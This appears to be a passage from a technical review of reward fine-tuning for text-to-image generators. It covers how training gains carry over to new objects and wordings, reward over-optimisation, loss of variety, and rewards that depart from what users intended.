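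Researchers would also need to test a skill other than position that leaves room for unlocking. Drawing a large, exact number of objects is a good candidate, since generators rarely draw exactly 13 chairs when asked. People would have to count the objects, because Bhatnagar's automatic judges were reliable only up to five. If the trained model succeeded more often with one image than the original does with hundreds, unlocking would not be limited to position. If training only raised the single-image success rate to the original's pass@32, users who need 13 chairs could do as well by generating more images with the original model and counting the chairs in each.

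A modern version of Lee and colleagues' comparison would test this for preferences. A developer would train a generator on a reward model built from human judgements, use the same reward model to pick the best of 4, 16 and 64 images from the original generator, and ask new raters which images they prefer. If raters liked the selected images as much as the trained model's, the remaining argument for this kind of fine-tuning would be that it takes less computation per image.

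## How far the training carries over to new objects and new wordings

A developer can generate several images for any prompt and select the best, as long as a person or program can judge them. But training uses a fixed list of prompts, and users ask for things that aren't on it. Flow-GRPO's GenEval training set has 33,199 different prompts, but they follow a few templates and name only the 80 kinds of object that its detector recognises. Someone who asks for an accordion to the left of a samovar will benefit from the training only if what the model learned about objects like cups and umbrellas carries over to new ones.

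Suppose a model has trained on "a photo of a cup left of a dog" and "a photo of a chair left of an umbrella". A later request can be new in at least four ways:

- a new prompt about familiar objects, such as "a photo of a cup left of an umbrella"
- a new object, as in "a photo of a samovar left of an umbrella"
- a new wording, such as "an umbrella with a cup standing on its left"
- a new kind of instruction, such as "a cup half hidden behind an umbrella"

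A high score on new prompts about familiar objects says little about the other three.

### Familiar objects in new prompts

The training carries over well to new prompts. Zhang and Liu measured Flow-GRPO's gains, including a rise from 16% to 94% on position, on GenEval's 553 test prompts, none of which is in the training set. Bhatnagar's human judges found similar gains on position prompts that he wrote himself.

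The counting prompts in the test are less new than some of the others. Counting prompts make up 29% of the training examples, but only 160 of them are distinct. Each of the 80 objects apparently comes with three possible numbers, which makes 240 combinations, and the 80 missing from training are the ones in the test. A model asked for four dogs had therefore been trained on two dogs, three dogs and four of many other things. The rise from 55% to 94% on counting shows that the model can combine a number and an object that it was trained on separately, but it is no reason to expect the model to draw 13 chairs correctly.

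Training on the exact prompt seems to add little. Zhang and Liu also tested the trained model on a second set of 256 prompts, 132 of which were in its training set. On two-object prompts, it got 92% right for those in the training set and 97% for new ones. The figures were 97% and 92% for counting, and 95% for both groups for colours. Only position showed a larger gap, 92% against 82%, and most of that came from four new prompts that the original model had never solved.

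In a smaller training run, 50 of the test prompts about familiar objects were also training prompts and nine were not. Both groups reached 53% after 78,000 images. The run used each training prompt only about once, so the model had little chance to memorise any of them.

### The early evidence on new objects

In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on five objects that they called unseen: bear, tiger, rabbit, rose and wolf. They list all five among the 25 objects used to build the dataset's prompts, but they state in a footnote that they used these five only for evaluation. The labelled images therefore presumably covered the other 20.

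On colour prompts, raters said the fine-tuned model's images matched the text better 57.2% of the time for new objects, almost the same as the 58.9% for familiar ones. The table makes the same split for the researchers' comparison between the fine-tuned model's images and those the reward model selected from the original model. It shows how often raters thought each side matched the prompt better, leaving out ties.

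| Type of prompt | Familiar objects: fine-tuned / selected | New objects: fine-tuned / selected |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 34.4% / 27.2% | 40.0% / 23.3% |
| Count | 32.8% / 35.0% | 53.3% / 27.2% |
| Background | 31.7% / 24.4% | 33.9% / 21.7% |

The fine-tuned model did at least as well against selection on new objects as on familiar ones, so there is no sign here that the benefit fades. I wouldn't conclude that the model is better at counting tigers than dogs, because the votes varied a lot and each row covers only a few prompts. The reward model was also only about 80% accurate on prompts about new objects, which may have weakened the selection.

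Lee and colleagues, however, use "unseen" for objects that were missing from the human labels. They also trained on 16,000 unlabelled images but don't say which prompts produced them, so the fine-tuning data may have included images of tigers scored by the reward model. Stable Diffusion's pretraining data almost certainly included tigers too, as the researchers acknowledge. Nearly every "new object" in this research is likewise new to the fine-tuning, but the generator has already learned roughly what it looks like.

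A few months later, Black and colleagues looked at how well training with two different rewards carried over, but they measured this only for the aesthetic score. After training a model on 45 common animals, they tracked the average score on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects, such as a toaster and a coffee cup. They reported that the improvement carried over very well to the other animals and less well to the objects. They plotted the scores as curves and did not give the values in the text.

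This is good evidence that a style carries over, but not that the ability to follow an instruction does. The aesthetic score depends only on the picture, so a model can raise it by drawing everything in the same attractive style. In an article about the work, Black and colleagues show a version of the model that tended towards minimalist black-and-white line drawings, and a footnote says that the scorer had a technical fault. That model's style also appeared in its pictures of everyday objects, so a mistaken preference can apparently spread to new prompts as easily as a sound one.

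Their other reward, which used a vision-language model to check the image against the prompt, is more relevant. The training prompts combined the same 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. Afterwards the model could draw "a capybara washing dishes", with a new animal, and "a duck taking an exam", with a new activity. But Black and colleagues support this with sample images and give no success rate, so it isn't clear how much better the model was than the original.

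They also report that the original model never succeeded on some training prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". They argue that this prompt could improve only because of what the model learned from other prompts, since on its own it would have earned no useful reward. This is plausible and agrees with the shared-weights explanation for position. A comparison with a second model trained on the dolphin prompt alone could confirm it.

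### Twenty objects held out

Zhang and Liu ran a more careful test in 2026. They removed 20 of the 80 object classes from the training prompts and trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the other 60 with Flow-GRPO. Their runs were much smaller than the one that produced the public model, with a single GPU and groups of eight images instead of 24.

The first run covered all the skills and used 14,000 images. On prompts about the held-out objects, the success rate rose from 46% to 53%. Counting improved from 55% to 65%, and giving two objects their own colours improved from 30% to 42%, but position stayed at 18%. Almost all of the gain came on prompts that the original model already solved sometimes, so sharpening seems to carry over to new objects fairly easily.

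The second run used only position prompts and continued for 95,000 images, which took 108 GPU-hours. The researchers sorted the test prompts by how many of their two objects had appeared in the training prompts. The last three columns cover only the prompts that the original model failed to solve in 32 images.

| Training images | Both practised | One practised | Neither practised | Unsolved before, both practised | Unsolved before, one practised | Unsolved before, neither practised |
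|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 24% | 25% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 25% | 25% | 14% | 3% | 6% |
| 64,000 | 40% | 33% | 31% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 38% | 40% | 45% | 11% | 14% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 40% | 42% | 41% | 12% | 13% |
| Public model, trained on all 80 classes | 94% | 94% | 89% | 94% | 91% | 78% |

After 26,000 images, the model had improved about equally on all three groups. But by 78,000 images, success had risen by 36 points where the model had practised both objects and by 23 points where it had practised neither, so nearly two thirds of the gain carried over. On prompts the original model had never solved, less than a third of the gain carried over.

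The model learned to position the objects used in training, and improved more slowly on other objects. One unfamiliar object in a prompt was enough to cause the delay, since prompts with one did no better than prompts with two. The training therefore didn't simply make the model follow the word "left", which should have worked for any object it could draw.

The held-out objects may be harder to place, but this explains only a small part of the gap, because the public model, which trained on all 80 classes, does nearly as well on them as on the others. Zhang and Liu also randomly reassigned the previously unsolved prompts to the groups 100,000 times, and these reassignments almost never produced a gap as large as the ones at 78,000 and 95,000 images. An unlucky choice of prompts is therefore an unlikely explanation, but an unusual training run is still possible because they did only one. A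 detector judged all the images, and each group had between 39 and 59 prompts.

The last 17,000 images changed very little for any group, and the researchers don't know why. The run may have reached a limit of its small set-up. The public model's configuration generates 95,000 images in about 82 training cycles, so the gap between practised and unpractised objects could still close in a full-length run. Testing the public model can't show whether it would, because that model's training included every object in the test.

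Developers should therefore add new objects before adding more prompts about the same ones. This is difficult with a detector limited to 80 classes, because it can't check for anything else. A vision-language model could also check for objects outside that list, such as accordions and samovars, although it would make its own mistakes.

### The same request in other words

People rarely type prompts like "a photo of a cup left of an umbrella". They might write a longer sentence, or the product might rewrite their prompt. To test whether trained models still work on reworded prompts, Wang and colleagues used the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to reword test prompts while keeping their meaning. They gave both versions to Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and to models trained with Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT.

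| Model | GenEval, original / reworded | Text accuracy, original / reworded | PickScore, original / reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3, without reward fine-tuning | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 22.30 / 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 / 0.81 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 23.33 / 23.13 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 23.63 / 23.21 |

On every measure, rewording the prompts improved the untuned model's results and worsened those of both trained models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the trained models had memorised superficial features of the training prompts instead of learning the underlying visual concepts.

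I think Flow-GRPO learned more than specific phrases, because a model that had only memorised phrases would have lost much more of its lead when the prompts were reworded. Its GenEval score is 34 points above SD3's on the original prompts and 18 points above on the reworded ones, so about half of the gain remains. For text accuracy, the lead shrinks from 41 points to 33, so about four fifths remains. These shares are rough, partly because the comparison model is listed as SD3, while Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT started from the newer SD3.5 Medium.

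The rewriter may also have caused some of the drop. If it leaves out the number of chairs in one prompt out of ten, a model that was getting 92% right will lose nearly all of those cases, while a model that was getting 58% right will lose fewer and has more to gain from clearer descriptions elsewhere. This is plausible because an untrained Qwen2.5 rewriter also made counting worse in the RePrompt experiments, although nobody had fine-tuned that generator on GenEval's templates. To separate the two causes, people would have to read the reworded prompts and discard any whose meaning has changed.

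Whatever its cause, this loss matters in practice because many developers put a prompt rewriter in front of the generator. If they first train the generator on short templates, the rewriter may then make the pictures worse.

### Training the rewriter and the generator together

Wang and colleagues respond to this problem by training both models in the same loop. They used FLUX.1-dev as the generator and a version of Qwen2.5-VL with three billion parameters as the rewriter. For each training prompt, the program does the following:

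1. It keeps two copies of the original prompt, and the rewriter writes six new versions.
2. The generator draws one image from each of these eight prompts, each with its own seed.
3. The scorer rates the eight images, and the program computes each image's advantage within the group, as in Flow-GRPO.
4. The generator learns from all eight images.
5. The rewriter learns only from its own six prompts. Versions that led to above-average images become more likely.

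The two models share the scores, but no gradient passes between them, so a developer can use a different algorithm for each. The rewriter also receives a reward of 1 for putting its answer in the required format, the same as the reward for a perfect image on GenEval.

The new wordings also make the images in a group more varied. FLUX.1-dev generates very similar images for the same prompt, which leaves the scorer few differences to compare. In the researchers' examples, the CLIP similarity between these images was 0.92 to 0.93, and rewording the prompt lowered it to 0.84 or 0.85.

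Keeping the original prompts is essential. An experiment varied how many of the eight prompts stayed unchanged, then tested the generator on GenEval's plain prompts with the rewriter switched off.

| Original prompts kept, out of eight | Position | Overall GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Oddly, keeping one copy of the original prompt works worse than keeping none. The researchers attribute this to the rewriter soon finding better wordings, so that the image from the original prompt nearly always scores lower than the others. Suppose a correct image scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and of eight images only the one from the original prompt is wrong. Its advantage is −2.65, and each of the other seven gets +0.38. The update pushes the generator away from what it drew for the original prompt, without a better image from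 the same prompt to move towards. If the program keeps two copies and one of them produces a correct image, that image gets +0.38, and the generator can learn what a good response to the original prompt looks like.

The row with no original prompts also tests carry-over in the opposite direction, from elaborate wordings to plain ones. That generator never trained on plain prompts, yet it scored 0.83 on them, compared with 0.66 for FLUX.1-dev before training. The best version reached 0.94, so about 60% of the gain carried over. I find this more convincing than the paraphrase test as evidence that wording matters, because the test prompts are short and clear, so garbled requests can't explain the lower score. Together, the two experiments suggest that roughly half of a GenEval gain carries over when the style of the prompt changes.

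With two original prompts kept, the trained generator scored 0.94 without the rewriter and 0.97 with it. A generator trained without a rewriter on twice as many images scored 0.93. Joint training therefore reached about the same score on plain prompts with half as many images, but its main benefit is that the rewriter now improves the score.

But the rewriter helps only if it is the one intended for the image generator. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with another language model, Qwen3, the score fell from 0.97 to 0.88, lower than with no rewriting. They accept this as a result of the design, since they intend the two models to be used as a pair. That may be fine for a company that controls its whole product, but it is a weakness in an open model that other people will connect to their own rewriters.

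It isn't clear whether joint training made the generator less sensitive to unfamiliar wording. The paraphrase test used models based on Stable Diffusion, while the jointly trained generator was FLUX.1-dev, so their losses of 11 and 6 points aren't directly comparable. A fair comparison would use Qwen3's prompts with the FLUX.1-dev generator trained without a rewriter. A score well below 0.88 would indicate that joint training had made the generator more robust.

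The rewriter works fairly well with generators it never trained with. It raised SD3's GenEval score from 0.58 to 0.77, while the untrained Qwen2.5-VL raised it only to 0.63. SANA, a small generator, improved from 0.62 to 0.70. Rewriters trained for each generator did better, reaching 0.83 for SD3 and 0.76 for SANA.

### Other benchmarks and other kinds of instruction

A gain may also depend on which benchmark supplied the training prompts. Wang and colleagues tested how accurately several models render text in images, using OCR-1k, whose prompts resemble the training prompts, and TMDB and OpenLib, two sets from another benchmark. The table gives text accuracy.

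| Model | OCR-1k | TMDB | OpenLib |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 Medium | Not reported | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| FLUX.1-dev after joint training, rewriter off | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Flow-GRPO scores about 40 points higher than SD3 Medium on the two unfamiliar sets, so its spelling ability clearly extends beyond the training prompts. It scores 24 points higher than Qwen-Image, a strong general-purpose generator, on the familiar OCR-1k benchmark but 21 points lower on OpenLib, so comparing the two models only on OCR-1k would lead to the wrong choice for OpenLib's prompts. The jointly trained model shows no such weakness, but it started from a different generator, so the training method may not be the only reason.

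There is much less evidence that the training carries over to new kinds of instruction. Flow-GRPO improved results on single-object prompts without training on any, but drawing one object correctly is already part of drawing two. Lee and colleagues show a rabbit as an oil painting, a pencil-like sketch and a 3D render, and "a zombie in the style of Picasso", all from a model trained only on counts, colours and backgrounds. These pictures suggest that the model could still handle other requests after training, but not that it got better at them. The duck taking an exam is more interesting because the training seemed to help with an activity the model hadn't practised, but the evidence is still only a picture.

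The measurements in this section also come mainly from short English prompts about common objects. A model that puts a cup to the left of an umbrella might fail when the same request is in the middle of a 200-word description with a dozen other objects. Uncommon objects add another difficulty, because the model may not reliably draw them at all.

Black and colleagues cite an encouraging result from language models, which got better at following instructions in other languages after being fine-tuned almost entirely in English. Image generators differ because this kind of training usually leaves their text encoder fixed. A request in Spanish will probably benefit only if the encoder already represents it in much the same way as the same request in English.

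### A test that varies the object and the wording together

Zhang and Liu suggest that researchers report gains separately for prompts inside and outside the training vocabulary. This would be easy and useful, but a detector's 80 classes and a single template would still limit what researchers could conclude from the results.

A better test would train the same generator several times with different random seeds, each time on 60 object classes and for as long as the public Flow-GRPO model. At about 2,000 GPU-hours per run, three runs would be affordable for a large laboratory. The researchers would then test every combination of these objects and wordings:

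- objects: practised, held out but on the detector's list, and not on the list at all, such as the samovar
- wordings: the training template, sentences by people who have never seen the template, long descriptions, and translations

People would have to judge the images, since no detector covers all the objects. A second group should check that each rewording keeps the original meaning. The test would also need images from the original generator for the same prompts, because otherwise a low score on samovars, for example, could just mean that they are hard to draw.

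If the model did as well on the held-out objects as on the practised ones by the end of training, it would have learned what "left of" means in general, and the gap at 95,000 images would have been due to too little training. If it still did much worse on the held-out objects, developers would need rewards that cover many more objects. If it did much worse with people's own sentences, even for practised objects, developers would also need to train on more varied wordings.

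A similar experiment could test new kinds of instruction by training a model on "left of", "right of" and "above", then testing it on "below", "behind" and "between". "Below" ought to be easy for a model that has properly learned "above", since it only has to swap the objects. "Behind" requires it to hide part of one object, which it would not have been rewarded for doing in training.

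## When the reward departs from what the user asked for

A generator rewarded by an object detector can fully learn "left of" and still disappoint a user who asks for a samovar to the left of an umbrella. The detector checks only which objects are present and where they are, so training can make the rest of the picture worse without lowering the score. Even a well-drawn picture may not suit the user, either because every seed gives nearly the same picture or because the user wanted something that most raters dislike.

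### High scores for bad pictures

Suppose a baker asks for a shop front with FRESH BREAD on the sign, and the developer has trained the generator with a text reader as the reward. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tracked this kind of training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using Flow-GRPO. From about the middle of the run, lettering filled more and more of each picture. By the end, the model spelled well, but its pictures had lost most of the scene around the words.

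Over-optimisation occurs when the reward rises while the images get worse. Lee and colleagues' early model, for example, oversaturated its colours. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO, the images developed horizontal and vertical stripes. The examples in *GARDO* have noise, blurred backgrounds and ripples along the edges of objects. A model trained using Flow-GRPO, with PickScore as the reward, drew nearly the same face on every seed and distorted people's bodies.

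A programmed reward doesn't measure most of the picture, and a learned one becomes unreliable as training makes the images less like the ones its raters judged. In their survey of GRPO methods, Liu and colleagues consider image reward models especially easy to exploit.

The KL penalty limits the damage. *GARDO* uses a standard result about where training with this penalty would end if it ran perfectly. For two images of the same prompt,

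p(image 1) / p(image 2) = [p₀(image 1) / p₀(image 2)] · exp[(r₁ − r₂) / β]

where p₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to draw a handsome shop front and a blurred one. The text reader misreads one letter of the handsome sign, so that image scores 0.9 and the blurred one scores 1. With β = 0.1, the ideal trained model draws the blurred image 2.7 times as often. With β = 0.02, it draws it 148 times as often. A weak penalty turns a small mistake in the reward into a near certainty, while a strong one also holds back the improvements that the developer wanted.

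### Applying the penalty to suspicious images

The researchers behind GARDO observe that an image needs the penalty only if its reward is misleading. Their program looks for such images by comparing the training reward with two other scorers, an aesthetic score and ImageReward:

suspicion = share of the batch the image beats on the training reward − average share it beats on the other two

A blurred shop front might score higher than 95% of the batch on spelling but only 20% and 30% on the other scores, which gives it a suspicion of 0.70. The program applies the penalty to about the most suspicious tenth of the images and leaves the model free to improve on the rest. Once the trained model has moved far enough from the original, the program measures the penalty against a recent copy of the trained model instead.

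The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval's reward. HPSv3 is a recent preference model that was not used in training. Variety is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt.

| Version | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.60 |
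| GRPO, penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty protected quality but slowed learning. GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage to quality, though both preference scores ended slightly below the original model's. The version with the ordinary penalty also skipped dividing by the standard deviation when computing advantages, so the results in its row don't reflect the penalty alone.

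A counting test shows how much a strong penalty can limit improvement. The researchers trained models on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. GRPO reached 9% with a penalty of 0.04 and 28% with none, and GARDO reached 38%. For eleven objects, GARDO reached only 18%, so someone who wants 13 chairs would still have trouble.

GARDO's weak point is its choice of scorers. If all three overrate the same kind of image, their scores agree and the program doesn't flag it. Replacing the original model in the penalty can also let slow changes add up, because after several replacements the penalty no longer ties the generator to the model the developer started with. In a longer run on text, spelling accuracy rose from 0.92 after 600 steps to 0.96 after 1,400, while the HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

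### Repairing the limit on each update

Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the clipping in Flow-GRPO, which limits how far one update can change a step's probability. For a flow model, the ratio ρ of the new probability to the old one satisfies

log ρ = −‖Δ‖² / (2s²) − Δ · z / s

where Δ is how far the update has shifted the centre of the step, s is the size of the added noise and z is the random draw. The second term averages zero, but the first is never positive. The values of ρ therefore tend to fall below 1, and good images hardly ever reach the upper limit. When Wang and colleagues counted, they found that Flow-GRPO never clipped an update at the upper limit. It did clip many at the lower one, almost all in the last step. The brake on overconfident updates was missing exactly where training most needed it.

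GRPO-Guard adds back the missing amount and rescales the result, so that only −Δ · z remains. It also evens out the influence of the denoising steps. The size of the update varied across steps by a factor of about 20 under Flow-GRPO and about 2.5 under GRPO-Guard.

The researchers measured quality by averaging the scores from three preference models (HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward), with the original generator's average set to 1. In each row of the table, the two trained models scored almost the same on the reward they were trained on.

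| Generator and reward | Quality, ordinary training | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard prevented nearly all of the loss in three of the four cases where ordinary training lowered quality, and about a third of it in the fourth. People who compared 100 pairs of images on the GenEval and text tasks also clearly preferred the quality of GRPO-Guard's images.

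The most troubling result is in the PickScore row, where ordinary training raised the quality measure to 1.16 even though this was the model with near-identical faces and distorted bodies. The three preference models evidently failed to detect faults that anyone could see by looking at several images together. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't correct flaws in the reward model. They suggest larger reward models, which would make training slower and more expensive.

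### Which purple bear did the user want?

Sometimes it isn't clear whether the reward or the generator is wrong. Zhang and Liu compared the public Flow-GRPO model with a version its developers trained without the KL penalty. The two did almost equally well on average on GenEval's prompts, but their success rates differed by more than ten percentage points on 117 of the 553 prompts. The table shows how many images out of 32 the detector accepted.

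| Prompt | Original model | Trained with penalty | Trained without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| a brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| a red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |
| a black teddy bear | 31 | 32 | 24 |

When trained with the penalty, the model kept drawing a purple toy, which the detector rejects because it classifies it as a teddy bear. Without the penalty, the model switched to drawing the animal and got a perfect score. It similarly learned to draw a brown orange as a dried slice.

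These gains came with losses elsewhere. Every image took on the same pale background, and different seeds gave nearly the same composition. The success rate fell more than ten points below the original model's on ten prompts, compared with one prompt for the model trained with the penalty. The detector registered the failed sandwiches but could not measure the change in background.

A toy was a reasonable guess for the bear. Real bears aren't purple, so most purple bears in photographs are presumably toys, and the original model may have learned this from its training images. A toy would probably suit someone designing a card for a small child, but it wouldn't suit someone illustrating a fantasy story about wild animals. The prompt doesn't specify which kind of bear the user wants, and the detector can't resolve this either, because its label "bear" reflects how somebody organised a list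 of object classes.

So the score of 32 out of 32 is evidence that the model learned the detector's meaning of "bear", not that it serves more users. The penalty only preserves what the original model tended to draw, which may not be what the user meant either. A generator that drew the toy on some seeds and the animal on others would suit more people than either trained model, because each user could pick the image they wanted.

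### The loss of variety

Training with the penalty also reduced variety. Zhang and Liu generated eight images for each of 200 prompts and used DINOv2, a network that turns images into vectors, to measure how far apart the vectors were. The average distance fell from 0.36 for the original model to 0.24 for the public Flow-GRPO model, and it fell on every skill.

Some loss of variety is welcome, because wrong images differ from each other in many ways and removing them makes the set more uniform. But when Zhang and Liu compared only correct images, on the 127 prompts with enough of them, the distance between images still fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so removing mistakes explains little of the change.

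A user who knows exactly what they want may not mind this. It matters more to someone making a poster for a café who hasn't yet decided between a drawing, a photograph and plain lettering. Suppose the style they would eventually choose appears on 10% of seeds. A set of eight images then has a 57% chance of including it. If training cuts the share to 1%, the chance falls to 8%, and the user may never learn that the style was an option. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) names digital art, advertising and game design as fields where this matters most.

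Nobody has to make a mistake for variety to disappear. The DiverseGRPO researchers divide a model's images for one prompt into kinds, such as front views and side views of an elephant. If kind k makes up a share wₖ of the images and has an average reward rₖ, training changes the share at the rate

dwₖ/dt = wₖ · (rₖ − average reward over all kinds)

The logarithm of the ratio between two shares therefore grows at a constant rate equal to the difference in their rewards. If front views average a reward of 0.80 and side views 0.78, and each starts at 50% of the images, front views make up 88% after 100 units of training time and 99.8% after 300. Few people would care about a difference of 0.02, and many would have liked a side view. The reward model scores each picture alone, so a picture earns no extra reward for being the only side view in the group.

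A KL penalty slows this loss of variety, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the program computes the penalty on images from the current model. Once the model has stopped drawing side views, the batch contains none, so nothing in the update pushes the model to draw them again. The title refers to the extreme case in which there is no penalty and the ideal trained model produces the single highest-reward image for every seed.

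The other problem is that the penalty is weakest early in denoising, while the layout is forming. Its formula divides by the amount of noise in the step, which is greatest early on. Yet in the DiverseGRPO experiments, the first third of the denoising steps accounted for about 66% of the variety among finished images.

### Three ways to reward variety

DiverseGRPO removes the division by the noise and applies the penalty only to the first four steps, leaving the later ones free to improve detail. It also changes the reward. For each prompt, the program sorts the group's images into clusters that look alike and gives each image a bonus:

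bonus = √(number of images in the group / number in its cluster)

In a group of 24 images with 20 front views and four side views, each front view gets a bonus of 1.10 and each side view gets 2.45. In one training run, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at step 720, and the bonus kept the model generating side views until late in training.

With PickScore as the reward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiverseGRPO's images differed from one another 18.8% more than Flow-GRPO's, as measured by a network trained to judge similarity as people do. With HPSv3 as the reward on FLUX.1-dev, the gain was 13.9%. DiverseGRPO's quality scores were equal or slightly better. However, the Flow-GRPO models had no KL penalty, which makes them easier to beat. The figures also compare two trained models, so they don't show how much of the original model's variety survived.

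The method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, called DRIFT, makes three changes:

- The program draws twice as many images as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, which leaves out those with extreme rewards.
- It adds random noise to the encoded prompt, mostly in the early steps, so that the same words lead to more varied layouts.
- It adds a bonus for images that differ from the rest of their group.

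Liu and colleagues report that DRIFT's images were 4% to 81% more varied than those of competing methods at equal reward, and earned 14% to 56% higher reward at equal variety. The gain evidently depends a lot on the task and the competing method. They say DRIFT reduces the collapse but isn't guaranteed to prevent it.

A bonus for being different can reward an image for a flaw, since an elephant with two trunks is also alone in its cluster. Instead of adding a bonus, GARDO multiplies an image's advantage by its distance to the most similar image in the group, but only if the advantage is positive. A two-trunked elephant with a below-average reward therefore gains nothing from being unusual. This part of the method raised variety on the GenEval task from 19.98 to 24.95, above the original model's level, without lowering the GenEval score.

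These remedies work well by their own measures, but the distance between vectors does not measure whether the differences are useful. Eight posters with the same glossy style but different camera angles might score well, yet the person choosing a style for the café would have only one option. A developer could test usefulness by giving people a vague task of their own and recording whether they find an image they want to use.

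### Average taste and the person who typed the prompt

Even a reward model that agrees perfectly with its raters can misjudge what a particular user wants. Suppose a user asks for a blurred, badly lit party photo, and the generator draws two images that look like bad phone photos and two that look professional. If the reward model scores the professional ones higher, they get positive advantages, and the update moves the generator away from what the user asked for. Clark and colleagues' model, which added rich detail to simple drawings, is a mild example.

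The safeguards against over-optimisation don't help here, because they rely on disagreement between scorers as the warning sign. PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score may all rate the professional photo higher, in which case GARDO wouldn't flag it. With a text reader as the reward, the method could even backfire. A crude, hand-painted bakery sign with perfect spelling would score higher than most of the batch on text and lower on the other two scores, just like an image that exploits the reward.

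A better remedy is to judge such images by whether they show the fault the user requested, instead of by their general appeal. A language model could pick out the prompts that call for this, much as Ban and colleagues' classifier picks out strict prompts, but only when the prompt makes clear that the user wants the fault.

Preferences about people raise a more serious concern. As an invented example, suppose that the original generator draws men 70% of the time for "a photo of a doctor", and that a reward model scores pictures of men 0.05 higher on average. With β = 0.01, the formula for training with a KL penalty implies that the ideal trained model would draw men 99.7% of the time. The same mechanism that removes side views of elephants can turn a slight bias among raters into the near disappearance of a group.

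Flow-GRPO's faces became nearly identical when PickScore was the reward, and DiverseGRPO found the same narrow range of faces and viewpoints for the prompt "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute". Both papers studied how alike the faces were, which doesn't show whose faces disappeared.

Two measurements would show whether a reward model has this problem. The developer could use it to score pairs of portraits that differ only in apparent age, sex or skin colour, with the same prompt for both. They could then count how often each group appears in the generator's images before and after training. The second measurement is essential because a score gap that seems negligible could still have a large effect after thousands of updates.

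Recruiting more varied raters than HPS's Discord users would make the reward fairer, but it would still reflect their average preference. If 60% of people prefer bright kitchens and 40% prefer dark ones, a single reward favours bright kitchens for everyone.

### Personal rewards

Supporters of preference training can reply that the reward needn't be the same for every user. Bai and colleagues found that weights fitted to each person predicted that person's choices clearly better than shared weights after only 31 to 60 earlier choices, which regular users of an image generator would make in the course of their work. HERO learned preferences that such weighted scores might miss, but it needed 512 judgements for a single prompt, which is too many for most purposes.

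Personal rewards reduce the conflict between majority and minority tastes, but they are less helpful when a request goes against the user's own habits. Someone who has chosen fifty bright, polished photographs will have a personal reward that strongly favours polish, even when they ask for an ugly one. Because the prompt may be the only evidence of what the user wants today, a sensible system would let a clear request override their past choices.

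The loss of variety also limits personalisation. Bai and colleagues' method searches for a seed that suits the user, but if earlier training has made every seed give nearly the same picture, there are few distinct pictures to choose from. A company that wants personal results therefore has a reason to preserve variety when it trains the shared model.

### Prompting can also override the user

Changing the prompt instead of the weights avoids only some of these problems. DALL-E 3's rewriter cancelled more than half of the new model's benefit, and Promptist added the same style terms to very different requests. A rewriter trained on a reward can also exploit the reward's mistakes.

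A user can at least correct a rewritten prompt if the product shows it. Someone who reads "a cuddly purple teddy bear on a child's bed" knows why the image shows a toy. After fine-tuning, the same decision is encoded somewhere in millions of weights, and the user sees only the resulting image.

Rewording the prompt can also bring back some variety, as it did for FLUX.1-dev in the PromptRL experiments. A user can do this by hand, asking once for a drawing and once for a photograph. But people can ask only for alternatives they have thought of, and someone who is still exploring wants the generator to produce others.

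### Asking the person who wrote the prompt

Most human evaluations show images to strangers, who know only the prompt. They can judge whether an umbrella is missing but can only guess which bear the prompt's writer meant. Pick-a-Pic is better evidence of intent because it asked people about their own prompts. However, a choice between two images shows only which is closer to what the person wanted, and both may be far from it.

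A direct test would start with people who need a picture for their own purposes. Before seeing any images, each would write the prompt and a private note saying what they hope to get and what they would reject. They would then see unlabeled sets of eight images from the original generator and from versions saved at several points during reward training, and mark every image they could use. Strangers would judge the same images from the prompt alone. Some prompts should ask for deliberately ugly pictures, and some should be ambiguous.

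The sample would have to be fairly large. With 100 comparisons, the measured preference rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Reliably detecting a true preference of 55% to 45% takes about 800 comparisons.

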